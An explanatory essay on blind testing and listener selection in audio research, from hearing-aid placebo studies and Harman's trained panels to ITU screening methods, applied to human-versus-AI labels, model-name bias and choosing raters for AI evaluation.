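### Changing expectations while the sound stays the same

Hearing-aid researchers have run stricter tests of expectation. They leave the sound exactly as it was and change only what people believe about it.

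Wu, Dorfler and colleagues (2024), in *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects*, gave 30 experienced hearing-aid users two fake fittings. One took up to an hour and included several hearing tests and fine adjustments, while the other took about five minutes. In both, the audiologist adjusted a decoy pair. After each fitting, the participants went home for three weeks with another pair, whose settings never changed. Even so, 22 of the 30 preferred the results of one fitting, with 14 choosing the long one and eight the short one. Average ratings for the two didn't differ significantly. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, 34 of 40 people had a preference.

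Most of these participants preferred one of two identical settings even after three weeks at home with each, although subjectivists argue that people judge sound best by living with it. The participants had hearing loss and weren't hi-fi enthusiasts, and one three-week period may have been noisier than the other, giving them a real reason to think something had changed. Still, the result suggests that expectation can bias listeners who have lived with a sound for weeks.

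Labels alone can affect ratings more consistently. Wu and colleagues describe a trial in which participants wore digital hearing aids labeled either "digital" or "conventional". People reported better results with the "digital" ones, and the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In laboratory tests, people also rated the sound of "new" hearing aids higher than that of identical "conventional" ones.

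A performer's reputation can influence listeners the way a brand does. The University of Arkansas' *Overcoming Bias About Music Puts the Brain to Work* describes a test that scanned 20 people's brains while they listened to pairs of piano recordings. They heard each pair twice. The researchers attributed one performance to a "world-renowned professional pianist" and the other to a student, then swapped the labels the second time. Overcoming the bias the labels created took deliberate effort.

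Even without a label, the suggestion that there are two things to compare is sometimes enough to make people report a difference. *Can You Trust Your Ears?* examined 15 years of published blind listening tests. Wherever the data allowed a check, listeners who heard the same sound twice strongly tended to report a difference.

### In what sense these are placebo effects

In medicine, a placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, though patients may still feel better after taking it. Audio writers use the word for a change that improves the listener's experience without altering the sound.

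People who report a difference between identical products may really experience one. Gneezy, Gneezy and Lauga (2014) describe two brain-scanning studies of taste. In one, the price people saw influenced how much they enjoyed the same wine. In the other, a soft drink tasted better to people who believed it was their favourite brand. Someone who hears deeper bass after buying an expensive cable may likewise be describing their experience accurately, and is mistaken only if they conclude that the cable changed the sound.

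Some people may give the answer they think the tester wants. That is less likely to explain another hearing-aid result, in which people understood more speech when the researchers called the device "new". They may have listened harder. But expectation doesn't always have such effects. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a false claim that a system used AI raised people's expectations of it but didn't improve their attitudes or measured performance.

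A tester can't tell from a rating whether a label changed what the rater experienced or only the answer they gave. Hiding the label prevents both, so a tester who wants to know about the product doesn't need to find out which happened.

### How to run a blind test

The tester has to hide the product's identity from the operator as well as the listener. An operator who knows which amplifier is playing may turn it up slightly, choose a flattering track, or sound hopeful when asking for a rating. A computer should choose the order at random and keep it hidden until the listeners have finished. If people must handle the equipment, one person can set it up behind a screen while another, who doesn't know the order, talks to the listeners. Toole and Olive don't say whether their operators knew which loudspeaker was playing.

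Every switch between products should look and sound the same and take the same amount of time. The early ABX comparator failed at this when a gap in the sound revealed the answer. An operator who swaps cables by hand should unplug and reconnect them on every trial, even when the same amplifier will play again. Loudspeakers should also play from the same position, and Harman later built a laboratory with an automatic shuffler for this purpose.

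Holt designed a blind test that people could do at home, without time pressure. The tester would seal three amplifiers in identical black boxes and add weights to the lighter ones. One amplifier runs hotter than the rest, so the other two boxes would contain heating elements to make the air they gave off equally warm. Volunteers would keep a box for as long as they liked, within reason, and write a review. Holt didn't offer to run the test because he expected the results to change nobody's mind.

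A comparison of blind and sighted ratings should keep everything else the same. Toole and Olive used the cloth screen only in the blind sessions. They removed the loudspeakers' own cloth grilles to compensate, so the screen probably had little effect on the sound. It would be safer to leave the screen up throughout and tell only one group, chosen at random, what is behind it. That would measure the effect of knowing the brand and price, and showing photographs could add the effect of appearance.

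Finally, the tester should ask the raters, after they have finished, to guess what they were rating. If they guess no better than chance, the blind probably worked. But a good guessing score doesn't prove that it failed, because people's guesses depend on what they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures came from a person or an AI. People thought their own favourite was human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while other people thought the same pictures were human-made only 54.6 percent of the time. The link between liking a picture and thinking a person made it was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones.

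Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer product A and 40 prefer B. None of them recognises either product, but all assume that the one they like comes from the more famous company, which makes A. Sixty will identify the products correctly, a score that random guessing would reach only about 3% of the time. The tester would wrongly conclude that the blinding had failed. To avoid this, the tester can ask a separate group to identify the products without rating them.

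Wrong guesses can distort ratings too. A rater who mistakes a cheap loudspeaker for an expensive one may rate it higher because of its supposed price. The analyst should therefore break down the ratings by what raters believed they were hearing as well as by what was playing.

### Labelling the same work as human or AI

Many experiments like Harman's have tested AI outputs by showing people the same text, picture or music under different labels. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 retellings from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. Then 556 people, and 13 AI models acting as judges, chose which of two versions fitted a style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

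| Labels | People choosing the AI version | AI judges choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points. The effect size, Cohen's h, was 0.28, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. That was enough to change the conclusion, since people significantly preferred the AI's versions when they saw no labels but had no significant preference when the labels were correct.

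The two labelled results for people average 54.7 percent, almost the same as the blind result. The labels therefore seem to have moved people about seven points in one direction or the other, without otherwise changing how they judged the writing. The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so Queneau's fame could explain some of the effect. AI judges showed a similar bias when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but Haverals and Martin didn't repeat that check with people.

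Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, showed 65 people pairs of paintings, one labelled as human work and the other as AI work. An AI model had made all the paintings, and each painting carried each label equally often. People rated the paintings labelled "human" 5.29 out of 7 and those labelled "AI" 4.87 (d = 0.42).

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether careful thought reduces the effect. Some participants saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number. Others looked for at least five seconds, with instructions to consider its meaning. The AI label lowered a painting's rating by 0.11 points in the hurried group (d = 0.10) and by 0.45 in the reflective group (d = 0.41). The label affected the reflective group about four times as much, so a tester can't rely on slow, thoughtful raters to ignore it.

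The results for music are less consistent:

- Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI-made tracks to 178 people. Those who thought they were hearing film soundtracks gave an average liking of 3.18 out of 5, and those who knew it was AI music gave 2.88. An analysis that allowed for differences between listeners put the gap at 0.21 points, which could be chance (p = 0.071). The choice of AI music program mattered more, at 0.59 points.
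- Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026), in *Moral echoes*, told 400 people that the same songs came from either a human musician or an AI. They found no significant difference on any measure. With a neutral description of the performer, the AI version scored about 4 points lower out of 100 for liking, but the margin of error ran from 10 points lower to 2 points higher. A small penalty is therefore still possible.
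- *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review, describes an experiment in which people liked classical music less when they thought an AI had composed it. For electronic music, the label had no consistent effect.

Stammer and colleagues told a third group that the music was a mixture of human and AI work, and asked them to guess the source of each track. This group's average liking was 2.87, as low as that of people who knew the music was all AI. Raising the question may have been enough to lower the ratings, which is a good reason to ask raters for their guesses only at the end.

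An AI label also lowers ratings of creative writing. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments with 27,000 people in 2023 and 2024. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2 percent on average. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including describing the AI as more human and presenting the writing as a collaboration. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), which pools many studies, finds small effects on how people perceive art and respond to it emotionally, and a moderate effect on the meaning they find in it.

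Whether raters get both labels or only one may explain part of this variation. Haverals and Martin, and Wang and colleagues, both showed the labels "human" and "AI" side by side, which invites people to compare the labels as well as the work. In the two music experiments, each listener got only one kind of label. If so, labels are especially likely to bias ratings of AI models, because raters usually see two answers together.

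A label also has less effect when people already know the information on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three chatbot labels with no label in an experiment with 2,610 participants. One label was a plain notice that the chatbot was AI, which users presumably knew already. It made no significant difference to how they saw the chatbot (every d was below 0.08).

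Some raters don't notice the label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants' trust in online comments varied with the stated source, but only 82.2 percent of participants could correctly say what that source was. An experiment that doesn't check whether people noticed the label may underestimate how much it affects those who did.

### Labelling answers with different models' names

Someone comparing AI models needs to know whether a model's name changes its rating, and the clearest figures come from AI judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's writing under true and false names. Claude's overall score was 60 percent under its own name and 18.48 percent under Gemini's. These models are now out of date, and people may not show the same bias.

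People probably don't ignore the names entirely, though. Companies call their models "pro", "mini" or "flash" to tell customers what to expect. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) predicts that users will be less satisfied with a model they believe is weaker, even when the technology is the same. But Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, found that an AI's arguments were equally persuasive whatever country people thought the AI came from.

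### Recognising a model without its name

Removing the model's name from an answer may not blind the rater. Models differ in how they open an answer, how often they use tables, and how they decline a request, so someone who uses one model every day may recognise it in a few lines. The Llama 4 variant, with its long answers full of emoji, would have been easy to spot. Visitors to a public ranking can also ask a model which company made it, and it may tell them.

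AI judges may also recognise their own writing by its style, even when it carries a false name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that this could have happened in some experiments with false names. Those experiments can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of recognition.

How much recognition matters depends on how often raters are right and how strongly they feel about the models. Take the seven-point shift in Haverals and Martin's experiment as an example, and suppose that raters have no labels but fully believe their own guesses. If they guess correctly with probability $r$, the correct guesses push the result one way and the wrong guesses push it back:

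$$\text{shift} = 7 \times \left(r - (1 - r)\right) = 7 \times (2r-1)$$

If raters guess the model correctly 60 percent of the time, the result moves by 1.4 points. At 90 percent, it moves by 5.6 points, and hiding the names has achieved little.

People aren't very good at telling AI work from human work. The typical participant in the picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed got 60 percent right. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) found only a very small link between what 71 musically trained listeners guessed and who or what had composed the music. But telling AI models apart is a different task, and regular users get a lot of practice at it.

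Before the main study, a tester can measure recognition by showing some people labelled examples from each model, then asking them to identify which model wrote new, unlabelled answers. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on paintings. They showed people pairs of one AI painting and one human painting, paid them according to how often they picked out the AI one, and kept only AI paintings that people didn't identify significantly more often than chance. But only about 60 people judged each painting, so one that 37 of them identified would still have passed. It is better to report the recognition rate with its margin of error than to say only that the answers passed.

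Several precautions can make recognition harder:

- **Remove names.** A program can search the answers for the names of models and companies and replace them with the same neutral phrase. The tester can leave out requests that ask the model about itself, and discard any comparison in which the identity slips through.
- **Make the display identical.** Both answers should appear in the same typeface and layout, and at the same moment. If one model writes faster than the other, its speed can give it away.
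- **Don't teach raters the styles.** A site that reveals the names after every vote gives its visitors practice in matching style to name. It can wait until the end of the session, and give each rater only a few answers from each model.
- **Blind the researchers.** Whoever excludes careless raters or settles disputed ratings should see the models only as codes until those decisions are final.

Rewriting every answer in one neutral style would hide the models' identities more thoroughly. But style is part of what users get, and rewriting can introduce errors or remove them. Rewriting makes sense in a study of factual content, but not in a study of which model people enjoy using.

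If raters still recognise the models, the tester can wait until all the ratings are in, ask raters which model they think wrote each answer, and compare the results for those who guessed right, guessed wrong or had no idea. A difference between these groups would be a warning sign of bias but wouldn't measure it, because people's guesses partly follow their preferences.

### When raters should see the label

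Alan Sircom, the editor of the magazine *Hi-Fi Plus*, defended sighted tests in a reply to Olive's article, arguing that they reflect how people choose and use products. Olive accepted that a company can use them to learn how brand, price and design influence buyers, and how much to spend on each compared with sound quality. But he objected to using them to find out how a product sounds.

The same distinction applies to AI. If a newspaper has to label articles written by AI and wants to know whether readers will trust them, the test should include the label. A blind test would measure responses to an unlabeled article, which the newspaper can't publish. Warnings can also change people's opinions. In the chatbot experiment with 2,610 people, telling people that the system tended to flatter users, and how that could affect them, slightly lowered their opinion of its answers (d = 0.14).

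The best design is often to assign people at random to see the work with or without its true label. The difference between the groups is the effect of the label, measured without deceiving anyone. Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, proposed a method of this kind for price tags. In a small wine experiment, a $5 tag lowered people's opinion more than a $50 tag raised it. To also measure the effect of a false label, as Haverals and Martin did, a tester has to mislead some participants and should tell them so afterwards.

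Labelled results may go out of date sooner than blind ones, because they depend on readers' attitudes to AI as well as on the text, and those attitudes are changing. The penalty found in the 16 writing experiments could persist, shrink or reverse.

Ratings for training should almost always be blind. A reward model is usually given the request and the answer, but not the name that the rater saw. If raters favour answers labelled with a famous model's name, and that model tends to open with a short summary, the reward model learns to reward opening summaries instead of the name. The developer would then train a new model to imitate the famous one's habits, whether or not they help users.

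## Choosing and training listeners

A blind test keeps the brand from influencing people's ratings, but it doesn't make them good at judging sound. One listener may notice a slight harshness and mark it down every time, while another may give the same loudspeaker a 4 in the morning and an 8 in the afternoon. In *Sound quality assessment*, Letowski complained that testers often put listening groups together ad hoc, although people's hearing abilities vary greatly.

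### Profession, experience and tested skill

People call someone an expert because they have a relevant job or reputation, have long experience, or have shown in a test that they can do the task. The same person doesn't always meet all three criteria.

In 1978, the Danish manufacturer Bang & Olufsen tested whether one type of phono cartridge, the part of a record player that holds the needle, was better than others. *Listening and Experience* (Hansen and Pramanik, 1992), written by two of the company's managers, describes the three-day test. The listeners were the engineers and technicians who designed the company's products. They heard an excerpt three times, twice with one cartridge and once with another, then picked out the two that matched and said which sound they preferred. Every combination was repeated. The listeners' answers varied so much between repetitions that the company considered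 the results meaningless. Reviewers from British audio magazines then took the same test and were much more consistent, though not perfectly so.

Long experience isn't a reliable guide to listening skill either. In *Selecting Participants for Listening Tests of Multichannel Reproduced Sound* (Wickelmaier and Choisel, 2005), 91 people filled in a questionnaire about their listening habits and experience, and 78 of them took tests of the quietest sounds they could hear, their spatial hearing and their ability to find words. Scores varied widely, and people's questionnaire answers didn't predict who would do well. Wickelmaier and Choisel chose 40 people by their test results and concluded that testing people on the task itself is probably the best way to choose a panel.

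*MP3 vs Wav*, a student thesis from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, compares untrained listeners with a group that included musicians, audiophiles and sound engineers. It reports no clear link between how many hours a week people listened critically and how they scored on a sound-quality test, though a modest link could still exist.

### A score for one listener

Preferences have no correct answers, but a tester can judge listeners by whether their ratings vary more between loudspeakers than between repeat plays of the same one. The F statistic is the ratio of these two kinds of variation. *Selection and Training of Subjects for Listening Tests on Sound-Reproducing Equipment* (Bech, 1992) examined a measure of this kind with 12 people who each took six tests, and Sean Olive later used it to compare Harman's trained panel with other listeners.

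For someone who rates $k$ loudspeakers $n$ times each,

$$F = \frac{n\sum_i(\bar{x}_i-\bar{x})^2/(k-1)}{\sum_i\sum_j(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i)^2/\left(k(n-1)\right)}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is a single rating, $\bar{x}_i$ is the listener's average rating for one loudspeaker, and $\bar{x}$ is the listener's average across all loudspeakers. The numerator measures variation between loudspeakers, and the denominator measures variation between repeat ratings of the same loudspeaker.

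Three invented listeners rate loudspeakers P, Q and R three times each, from 0 to 10:

| Listener | P | Q | R | Between loudspeakers | Between repeats | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 8, 7.5, 8.5 | 6, 6.5, 5.5 | 4, 3.5, 4.5 | 12 | 0.25 | 48 |
| Erratic | 10, 6, 8 | 4, 8, 6 | 6, 2, 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Easily pleased | 9, 9.5, 8.5 | 8.5, 9, 9.5 | 8, 9, 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The consistent listener's averages are 8, 6 and 4, and the overall average is 6, so the top of the ratio is $3 \times (2^2+0^2+2^2)/2 = 12$. Two of the three ratings for each loudspeaker differ from its average by half a point, so the squared differences add up to 1.5. Dividing that by $3 \times 2 = 6$ gives 0.25 for the bottom of the ratio, so F is $12/0.25 = 48$.

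The erratic listener has the same averages, but two of the three ratings for each loudspeaker are two points away from its average. This lowers F to 3, which someone rating at random would reach about one time in eight. The easily pleased listener repeats ratings as closely as the consistent one but rates all the loudspeakers about the same. The resulting F is 1, about what random ratings produce.

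### Harman's comparison of trained and untrained listeners

Olive's main study, *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003), compares 256 untrained listeners with a trained panel of 12. Over 18 months, 36 groups took the same double-blind test of four loudspeakers. They listened to four pieces of music and rated their preferences on an 11-point scale, while Harman's automatic shuffler controlled for loudspeaker position.

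The untrained listeners were audio retailers, magazine reviewers, marketing and sales staff, and college students. Olive (2008), in *Differences in Performances of Trained Versus Untrained Listeners*, gives each group's average F as a percentage of the trained panel's. A contributor to *The reviewer's reviewing system*, a discussion on an audio forum, quotes the size of each group from the 2003 paper:

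| Group | Listeners | Average F, relative to the trained panel |
|---|---|---|
| Trained panel | 12 | 100% |
| Audio retailers | 215 | 35% |
| Professional reviewers | 6 | 20% |
| Marketing and sales staff | 21 | 10% |
| College students | 14 | 4% |

The reviewers did poorly although magazines paid them to judge equipment. The students tended to give all four loudspeakers similar, very high ratings, like the easily pleased listener above. Olive speculated that the students had grown used to low-quality MP3 files and cheap earphones. But he later reported in *Some New Evidence That Teenagers May Prefer Accurate Sound Reproduction* that teenagers could recognise and appreciate better sound when they compared it directly with worse, so youth alone probably doesn't explain the students' poor performance.

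Because F is a ratio of squared differences, a fivefold difference in F means that the reviewers' repeat ratings were a little more than twice as scattered as the trained listeners', relative to the gaps between loudspeakers. It doesn't mean that a trained listener's hearing is five times sharper. F translates more directly into panel size. If everyone had the same taste, about three retailers or five reviewers would match the precision of one trained listener. Olive mentions other researchers' estimates that one trained listener is worth at least eight untrained ones.

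The trained panel's lead is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are less certain. There were only six reviewers, which other members of the forum objected to. The 2003 paper describes the reviewers as about equal to the marketing and sales staff, so the order of those two groups is doubtful. A small group's average F is also unreliable, because one listener who happens to repeat ratings almost exactly gets a very high F and can pull the average up.

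The score also depends on what people are rating. Olive ran another version of the test with only three of the loudspeakers, and listeners' F values were about seven times higher on average. A tester can therefore compare listeners who took the same test, but can't judge a listener from an F of 50 alone.

The comparison also doesn't show how much training helped. Harman chose its panel using scores from its training exercises, and the panel had taken part in many controlled tests. The panel's lead over the other groups therefore reflects a combination of ability, training and practice. To isolate the effect of training, a tester would have to randomly assign untrained people to training or no training, then have both groups rate the same loudspeakers.

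### The groups ranked the loudspeakers alike

The trained and untrained listeners differed greatly in consistency, but *Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?* (Olive, 2008) describes their loudspeaker rankings as essentially the same. Six months before the journal paper, Olive (2003) had reported similar preferences at a convention, based on 28 tests with 199 listeners. The trained listeners gave lower ratings and mostly used the bottom half of the scale, so a tester shouldn't compare a trained panel's ratings of one product with the public's ratings of another.

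Erratic listeners can agree with consistent ones on average, because random errors tend to cancel out. In the invented table, the two kinds of listener have identical averages. With 215 retailers, even large random errors would have little effect on the group's average. A member of the audio forum noticed that the six reviewers also ranked the loudspeakers in the same order as the trained panel, while some other groups differed slightly. The reviewers' tastes may have been ordinary, even if their individual ratings were unreliable.

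This agreement covers only four loudspeakers, which differed clearly enough for the combined ratings to separate every pair. It is also weaker evidence about the general public than the total of 256 suggests, because 84 percent of the untrained listeners sold audio equipment in shops, and all the others except 14 students worked in the industry or reviewed its products.

### Teaching listeners to recognise faults

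Harman trains its listeners with exercises in which a computer adds a known fault to music. Olive (2009) describes the company's software, *How to Listen*, which covers tone, the position of sounds in space, loud and soft passages, and distortion. The listener identifies or rates each fault and gets immediate feedback, and the software adjusts the difficulty to the listener's ability. Unlike a preference test, these exercises have right answers, because the computer added the fault.

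*A Method for Training Listeners and Selecting Program Material for Listening Tests* (Olive, 1994) reports a test of an early version of the training. Eight untrained people with normal hearing listened to loops of 10 to 20 seconds from 20 recordings, including pink noise. A filter raised or lowered the bass, the treble or one of two middle ranges by 3 dB, and the listeners matched what they heard to a graph of the filter's effect. They could always play the unaltered version for comparison.

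The average score rose from 65 to 80 percent over five sessions of 32 trials each. Individual listeners' averages ranged from 31 to 82 percent, a much bigger difference than the gain from practice. Olive attributes this range to motivation, attention and listening ability, since everyone's hearing was normal. Over a few sessions, choosing the right people may matter more than training them.

The recording made a large difference too. Listeners were right 88 percent of the time with pink noise but only 54 percent with a jazz piano trio. They did well with a Tracy Chapman song, which has plenty of energy across the whole frequency range. A solo instrument may contain almost no sound in the range that the filter changes, so even a skilled listener would hear little or no difference. Listeners also confused a bass boost with a treble cut, since both shift the balance towards the bass.

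Training may not explain all of the gains. Olive's account of the third session mentions four recordings. If each session used a different four, easier music in the later sessions could explain some of the improvement. The exercise also had no untrained group for comparison, and it didn't test whether people who got better at matching graphs also got better at rating loudspeakers.

Bang & Olufsen started a permanent listening panel in 1982. It advertised among its staff and chose seven members and a reserve who liked music and were willing to spend some free time listening. Hansen and Pramanik describe compulsory weekly sessions, each on a subject such as one instrument in an ensemble or the acoustics of a room. The company paid for members to attend concerts so they would compare recordings with live sound. Members pointed out faults rather than choosing between products, and they used a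 shared vocabulary that the engineers could understand.

For a single test, training can be much shorter. ITU's sample instructions for BS.1116 give listeners up to three hours in the morning to study everything they will grade blind in the afternoon. ITU says this can turn some people who start with little ability into experts for that test, but gives no figures. Training can also determine whether listeners hear a difference at all. Intagliata reports in *Human Ears Can Hear Better-Than-CD Quality (Just Barely)* that people could tell high-resolution sound from CD quality only after training.

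### Whether the skill transfers to other faults

Olive's 1994 exercise taught people to recognise changes in tonal balance, and he notes that other kinds of fault probably need other music and exercises. The experiment did not directly measure transfer by training people on one kind of fault and testing them on another.

Indirect evidence suggests that listening skill is fairly specific to the task. Wickelmaier and Choisel found no correlation between how quiet a sound people could hear and how well they did in the test of spatial hearing. The ITU warns that someone who passes a preliminary screening may be expert enough for some experiments in a series but not for others. A listener who did well when codecs had obvious faults may miss the subtler faults of a better one.

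Testers who want a very small panel need listeners who have already been accurate and consistent in similar tests, according to ITU's *Pre-selection methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2023). The listeners should preferably specialise in the type of codec under test.

The procedure also affects how much skill listeners need. In *Indirect scaling methods applied to the identification and quantification of auditory attributes*, Wickelmaier (2005) argues that putting a number on a sensation takes considerable training, while saying which of two sounds has more of some quality is much easier. The 40 listeners he and Choisel had selected weren't professionals, but simple paired choices measured their preferences reliably.

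Even skilled listeners still need a blind test, as Harman's sighted sessions showed.

### Selecting a panel with repeated items

The ITU recommends that listeners on a MUSHRA panel have normal hearing and some practice in critical listening. Hearing loss can make ratings less consistent, so a hearing test is a sensible first step. But the range of scores in the 1994 exercise shows that normal hearing isn't enough, so the tester also needs to see each candidate do the task.

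ITU's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014) describes a screening method called the expertise gauge, or eGauge. Every candidate rates the same items at least twice, in a pilot test or the main one. A pilot should include the full range of faults in the main test, because otherwise someone who can hear only the obvious ones would pass.

Software then calculates each listener's discrimination and reliability. Discrimination is an F value like the one above. Reliability is the average spread of the whole panel's ratings divided by the variation in the listener's repeat ratings. In the invented table, the easily pleased listener is as reliable as the consistent one, and both are 16 times as reliable as the erratic one. But the easily pleased listener discriminates worst of the three.

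To set a pass mark, the software shuffles each listener's ratings among the systems 150 times and recalculates the listener's reliability and discrimination scores. This shows how listeners would score if they gave the same ratings without regard to the sound. ITU calls the threshold the noise floor, and a listener has to be above it on both measures to count as experienced. ITU advises training everyone else and leaving out their ratings.

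The reliability score depends on how much of the scale a listener uses. If two listeners rank everything identically but one spreads the ratings over twice as much of the scale, that listener's gaps and errors are both twice as large. Their discrimination is the same, since F is a ratio, but the one who uses more of the scale scores only about a quarter as high for reliability. Explaining the scale clearly and letting listeners practice with it before the pilot should reduce such differences.

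eGauge also measures agreement, which is how close a listener's ratings are to the panel's average. The chart that separates experienced from naive listeners ignores this score, and rightly so. A listener who reliably hears a fault that nobody else notices will disagree with the panel, and may be its most useful member.

### Whether trained listeners speak for the public

ITU's advice on choosing listeners has changed. ITU (1990) reasoned that laboratory tests should concentrate on the opinions of non-experts because experts are such a small part of a normal audience. ITU (2003) states that "expert listeners are always preferred to non-expert listeners".

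Even so, BS.1116 warns that results from a selected panel are "not primarily intended for extrapolation to the general public". Strictly, they hold only for the experts who took part, according to BS.1116. It also warns that screening people in advance makes a test more efficient but can limit the relevance of its results.

ITU still has a good reason to use experts to test for small faults. Customers will use a new codec for years, with all kinds of music, and may eventually notice problems that they would miss in a short test. ITU observes that most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to faults after hearing them often. A trained panel can find in an afternoon the faults that might annoy the public later. But detecting a fault this way doesn't show how much it will bother other listeners.

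Olive makes the stronger claim that a company can safely use trained listeners' preferences to predict the public's. A high F score can't establish this, because F doesn't measure whether a listener is right. If the consistent listener in the invented table swapped the ratings for P and R, F would still be 48, but that listener would now like best what the others like least.

The 2003 study had some evidence besides the ratings. The highest-rated loudspeakers had the flattest measured frequency response, including in the sound they sent to the sides. They changed the tone of the music least, which is a reasonable standard of accuracy. But the study tested only four loudspeakers, so other features could have produced the same ranking.

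Training could also teach people to like whatever the trainer likes. Harman's exercises present the unaltered recording as correct and every change to its tonal balance as a distortion, so a trained listener might learn to prefer a flat response. The best evidence against this is that people who hadn't done the exercises preferred the same loudspeakers. Training is therefore unlikely to have created the preference, although many of the retailers may have picked up the industry's standards at work.

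Bang & Olufsen worried about the same thing. Hansen and Pramanik warn that a permanent panel can become "a vehicle for a particular kind of sound". The company relied on live concerts to prevent this and lent panel members its competitors' products. But it also gave each member a full set of Bang & Olufsen equipment to use at home, which could easily have had the opposite effect.

### Evidence from outside Harman

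Most of the evidence that trained and untrained listeners agree comes from Harman. Olive worked there for 32 years until he retired in 2025, according to Crutchfield's *Sphere of influence*. A manufacturer saves a lot of money if a dozen employees can stand in for its customers. Blind testing protects the ratings from this financial interest, but it doesn't protect the choice of which loudspeakers to test, which listeners to use or which studies to publish.

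In *Relationships between experienced listener ratings of multichannel audio quality and naïve listener preferences* (2005), Rumsey, Zielinski and colleagues asked many inexperienced listeners which surround-sound recordings they preferred. The researchers had degraded the recordings, giving some a narrower range of frequencies and others fewer separate channels. A simple formula adequately predicted these preferences from experienced listeners' ratings of overall quality.

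Rumsey and colleagues predicted the public's preferences more accurately when they used experienced listeners' separate ratings of tone and spatial accuracy. Experienced listeners and the public gave these qualities different weights when judging a recording as a whole. A trained panel may therefore be more useful for measuring each quality than for deciding how much each one matters. Testers can learn the weights from the public.

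*Evaluation of Spatial Audio Reproduction Methods (Part 2)* compares eight audio systems, from cheap consumer ones to professional ones. Experienced and inexperienced listeners both preferred systems with more spatial content, and liked those with five and nine channels best. This agreement isn't surprising, because the systems varied widely in quality, and the two groups might still disagree about two similar products.

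### Headphones and the listeners who want less bass

Harman's later headphone tests included more people from outside the trade. The researchers imitated every model on one physical headphone by changing its frequency response, so listeners couldn't recognise a product by its look, weight or feel. Olive (2022) summarises a test with 238 people in four countries, which found no significant effect of listening experience or country on preference. Age did affect preference, and listeners over 55 wanted more treble and less bass than the others (Acoustics Today, 2022).

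Harman then tested 31 headphone models, priced from $60 to $4,000, with 130 trained and untrained listeners. On average, both groups preferred headphones with a frequency response close to one Harman had developed, known as the Harman target. The Audio Engineering Society (AES) reports similar results from a separate test of 30 in-ear models with 36 trained and 35 untrained listeners.

An average can hide a minority with different tastes, so the researchers sorted the listeners in the 31-model test by which headphones they liked. Three groups emerged, which differed mainly in how much bass they wanted. Acoustics Today gives the share of each kind of listener in each group:

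| Listeners | Close to the target | More bass | Less bass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Trained | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Untrained | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Men | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| Women | 56% | 4% | 40% |
| Aged 50 and over | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Trained and untrained listeners were about equally likely to prefer the target, which supports Olive's claim. But a quarter of the untrained listeners and none of the trained ones wanted less bass. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. If each trained listener also had a one-in-four chance of wanting less bass, then even with panels as small as 20, only about one in 300 would include nobody who wanted less.

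Training may have changed what people liked, or the trained panel may have had fewer women and older people, who were much more likely to want less bass. Hearing loss could explain some of the older listeners' preferences. The published shares don't break down trained listeners by age and sex, so they can't separate these explanations.

Whatever the cause, a company that relied on this trained panel would have chosen a headphone that suits most people, but would not have learned that a fifth of its listeners wanted less bass. To find out, it could have had the panel narrow down the designs and then tested the best few with a larger sample of customers that included enough women and older people. The company could then keep the target as the default and add a bass control, as Acoustics Today suggests.

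## Choosing and training raters of AI outputs

AI developers also have to decide how much to rely on specialists and how much on ordinary users. Harman tested its listeners' consistency by playing them the same loudspeaker more than once. Many people who rate AI outputs have passed no such test. They were hired on the basis of a résumé or happened to be using the product.

### Who rates AI outputs

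*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited crowd workers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them $14 an hour for about half an hour's work. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal details. In the instructions, the researchers asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, without suggesting that a more personal one was better.

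Developers hire similar workers through data companies. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a public report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic says these workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, according to a passage reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. Contractors had 133 million chats on the company's feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Customers can also act as raters, since Anthropic lists user feedback among its possible training data.

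Specialists cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes companies such as Mercor, which place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists people who take this work, including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and full-time workers seeking a second income.

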